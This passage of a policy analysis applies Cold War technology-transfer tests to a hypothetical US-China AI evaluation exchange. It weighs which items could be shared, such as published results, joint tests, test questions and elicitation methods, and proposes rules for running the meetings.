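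In the table, "open" means that the delegates may discuss an item freely. "Reviewed" means that a technical reviewer approves the plan and any documents beforehand.

| Item | How active the transfer is | Lead time at stake | Grey-area criteria met | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Passive | None | 1 | Open |
| Joint test of a public model | Moderately active | Little, if both sides use published methods | 1, perhaps 2 | Reviewed |
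| Unpublished test questions | Mostly passive | Little, but the test may become useless | 1, perhaps 4 | Withheld |
| Elicitation methods taught over nine months | Highly active | Possibly much of a lead measured in months | 1 and 2; also 3 and 4 for the best private methods | Withheld |
| How safeguards fail | Passive, because a sentence may be enough | Little | 1 and 4, perhaps 2 | Withheld until fixed |

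All five items meet the first criterion because AI developers can use new findings almost immediately. This criterion therefore does not distinguish between them, so the other three matter more.

**Published results** are the easiest case, since a Chinese evaluator can read them without attending a meeting. But people discussing a paper can reveal more than it contains. *Controls on Sensitive Research* notes that Soviet collectors had gained useful information at conferences, and Bucy's task force thought that short commercial visits could fill specific gaps in a receiver's knowledge. An American who explains which of several unpublished approaches worked best might fill such a gap, so the delegates need to know before the meeting what they may say beyond the published results.

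**A joint test of a public model** has a recent precedent among friendly governments. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an exercise by evaluators from nine members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Singapore led one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led another on cybersecurity. The evaluators focused more on problems with their methods than on the models' scores. In the part on fraud and leaks, they compared the judgements of AI graders with those of human graders.

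The American and Chinese groups could similarly each run the same published tasks on their own computers and then compare their scoring. This would avoid giving either side access to the other's systems, a risk of joint tests that Bucknall and colleagues identified. A reviewer would still need to see the results before publication, because attackers could learn from them which free model was most useful.

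Both tests overlook a harm that could come from sharing **unpublished evaluation questions**. Bucy's task force would probably have worried little about a list of questions shared without any teaching. Corson's panel would also have left the questions unrestricted, because they are not a production process and would give the Chinese armed forces little immediate advantage. But if a developer trained a model on the questions, the United States would lose a useful evaluation even if China gained nothing of military value.

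The evaluators could share questions they no longer use. They could also test a model in a protected environment that keeps the questions private. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials suggest such testing is possible, though the trials do not show that the environment would withstand a determined government.

Elicitation methods come closest to the industrial know-how that worried Bucy. The Defense Science Board task force drew a steep "teaching path" for a country that received active help and a flatter path for one that relied on its own research. A visitor who spent nine months working beside experienced evaluators could follow the steeper path.

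The answer depends on which methods the visitor would learn. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations use some of the same methods as American and British evaluations. Methods that Chinese evaluators already use would not meet the third and fourth criteria. But a visitor to an American laboratory might also learn the best private methods, so the placement should not go ahead as proposed.

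Knowledge of how safeguards fail is useful to attackers, who might be criminals with no connection to either government. The Chinese armed forces might gain little from it, so a strict reading of Corson's third criterion would leave most of it unrestricted. Bucy's ranking would also give it low priority, because a delegate could reveal a weakness in one sentence without training anyone.

A better answer comes from a different part of the Corson report, where the panel wanted the government to classify properties of weapons that would help an enemy develop countermeasures. An unfixed weakness in a model's safeguards is similar, even though the model is not a weapon. Evaluators should share the details only with the developer until the developer has fixed the weakness. A reviewer could then approve a general description that other developers could use to check their own models.

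### Where the two tests disagree

The tests differ most clearly when a visitor spends a long time learning something already widely known. If the Chinese evaluator spent nine months studying published elicitation methods at an American university, the project would need tight control under Bucy's ranking because of the continuing contact, but it would stay open under Corson's criteria because the evaluator could learn the same methods elsewhere.

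Bucy's reasoning about lead time also supports allowing this visit, since it let officials release knowledge that a receiver would soon have anyway. The task force never explained how to choose between its ranking and its lead-time rule when they conflicted. The lead-time rule is more persuasive here, because repeated contact can do little harm if the visitor learns nothing that China lacks. Officials would still have to make sure that the visitor worked only on published methods.

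The disagreement over the joint test is smaller. The Corson criteria would leave the test open, while Bucy's ranking would give officials reason to watch the four meetings a year where the same people solve problems together. Reviewing the plan and results takes account of this concern without stopping the work.

Officials could therefore use Corson's criteria to choose the subjects of an exchange and Bucy's ranking to choose its format. A written document that both governments have approved is safer than a long conversation when the subject is sensitive. Continuing contact helps people learn, which is an advantage if the subject is harmless.

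### When the other side is supposed to learn

The Bucy and Corson reports mostly treated what the other side learned as a loss. The hypothetical AI evaluation exchange, however, would fail if Chinese evaluators left its meetings no better at testing models.

Bucy's task force recognised one possible benefit, that the United States might receive technology in return. It advised officials to list in advance the fields in which communist countries were ahead, so that exporters could not use vague promises of a fair trade to get around controls. It found no opportunities for such a trade in the four industries it studied. It did not consider whether Americans might benefit directly from something another country learned.

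That kind of benefit has precedents in nuclear safety. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

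Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* finds that such cooperation had a mixed record and argues that whether it was possible depended partly on the features of the technology. RAND cites the same devices as evidence that specialists who already know each other can cooperate more easily later. It also warns that help with safety must not make Chinese AI more capable.

Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and nuclear safety and was "eager to learn", while the United States led in all three. This shows that an unequal exchange can still suit both governments. But the cooperation began during the political opening of the 1970s, when American officials worried much less about competition with China than they do now.

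These cases suggest two further questions for each item on the agenda:

- Would Americans be safer if Chinese evaluators knew this?
- Can they learn it without also learning how to make a model more capable or more dangerous?

Sharing scoring methods would probably make evaluations more reliable without giving much help in building models. A Chinese evaluator might learn, for example, how many attempts to allow a model or how to check an automatic grader against human graders. Sharing the best elicitation methods would also help evaluators find dangers, but the same methods make a model more capable.

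The old tests don't count the dangerous releases an exchange could prevent, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose Chinese companies release ten major models a year, one of which has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that Chinese evaluators now miss that model half the time, and that better scoring methods would reduce this to one time in five. They would then catch 0.3 more dangerous models a year. If companies delayed the release in half of these cases, the exchange would prevent about one dangerous release every seven years.

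Suppose the exchange also shortened the US lead by two weeks. Bucy's method would count the two weeks, but neither it nor Corson's criteria would count the prevented release. Officials would have to decide whether preventing one release every seven years was worth losing two weeks of the lead. The answer would depend on how dangerous the model was and whether someone else would soon have released a similar one.

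Nobody has reliable figures for this calculation. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately focused on risks and left the benefits of particular areas for later research, so their ranking is more useful for finding a relatively safe subject than for deciding whether an exchange is worthwhile.

The safest kind of exchange may also achieve very little. Bucy ranked relationships by how well they pass on knowledge so that the most effective ones could be restricted, but a government that wants to teach can use the same ranking to choose them. Exchanging published papers would probably do little to improve Chinese testing. A long placement would do much more, and for the same reason it would be dangerous if the visitor studied advanced elicitation methods.

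The governments could get some of the benefits of long contact by changing what the visitor studies. The Chinese evaluator could spend nine months at a university studying why test results are unreliable, instead of learning private elicitation methods in a company laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues thought that research on the basic science of evaluation was less likely to reveal sensitive information about current systems. The visitor would also find it harder to drift into more sensitive work, as some Soviet visitors had done, because the university would not have access to unreleased models.

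### Rules for running the meetings

Nobody compared Cold War exchanges that followed a particular rule with similar exchanges that did not, so the evidence for any rule comes mostly from the experience of officials and participants. This evidence supports five precautions, some more strongly than others.

The governments should **fix the scope in advance**. For the Joint Verification Experiment, the US and Soviet governments agreed beforehand what their specialists would measure and how. Bucknall and colleagues give another example, the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A country could inspect the aircraft before the flight.

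The evaluators could likewise agree on the model, the tasks, the software and the number of attempts before they met. Kimmel advises the governments to begin official talks with only one or two narrow subjects. The wording of each subject should describe what people will share, because a forbidden subject can return under another heading, as it did in the Soviet corrosion project. A meeting on "how to score published hacking tasks" is much easier to check than one on "AI safety", which could include almost anything.

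Officials should also **try changing a programme before refusing it**. Most of the Soviet visits that worried COMEX went ahead with changes, so such changes were practical, though they may not always have prevented losses. In the invented programme, officials could replace current test questions with old ones and move the placement to a university, without cancelling the meetings.

Applying these tests requires reviewers who know the subject. The National Academies panel found that intelligence agencies had too few people who could compare American and Soviet abilities in a given field. Without such comparisons, officials who were unsure found it safest to refuse. An official who does not know what Chinese evaluators can already do will have the same reason to reject a harmless exchange. The panel also found that voluntary review of cryptography papers worked under special conditions: researchers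 understood the danger, the field was small, and the reviewing agency had unusually good technical staff. AI evaluators probably understand the danger too, and their field is still fairly small, so a similar arrangement might work if CAISI had enough experts.

The evidence for sending senior specialists is more mixed. The National Academies subpanel found exchanges of senior scientists more balanced, but officials had worried about many of the Soviet Academy's nominees. Experienced American evaluators can recognise a revealing question, but they may also know about unreleased models and unfixed weaknesses.

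The American group should therefore include senior people who understand testing but have not recently had access to company secrets. This would reduce the risk of accidental disclosure, though it might exclude some of the people with the most to teach. Having hosts invite at least half of their visitors, as the Corson panel proposed, would help both sides get people with relevant experience.

**Reports after each meeting** would let officials compare what happened with what they had approved. During the Cold War, American scientists often filed them late or not at all. Soviet visitors, by contrast, had to report on what they learned abroad, according to the National Academies panel, and there was evidence that good reports might improve their chances of travelling again. If American evaluators did not write reports, Chinese officials might know more about the meetings than American officials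 did.

The governments could postpone the next meeting until all the reports from the last one had arrived. American delegates should record what they learned as well as what they disclosed, because a report that covers only losses would repeat the main fault of the old tests. It would also help to check later whether Chinese evaluators had changed their methods, since the exchange was meant to change them. The Corson panel suggested that the White House science office weigh the advantages and disadvantages of scientific openness, and some office would have to do the same for this programme.

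Finally, the contact should have **a sponsor that can monitor it**. American intelligence agencies had warned that visits outside official programmes would be much harder to monitor. For the hypothetical meetings, CAISI could keep a list of delegates, approve documents and handle requests for further contact. If a Chinese evaluator later emailed an American a detailed question about elicitation, the American would know whom to consult.

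This rule could weaken some useful unofficial contacts, because people may speak more openly when no government is present. A sponsor with close links to intelligence agencies would also give Chinese officials good reason to suspect the American delegates. The Cold War evidence supports supervision mainly for repeated technical work, so there is less reason to supervise every conference or conversation about published research.
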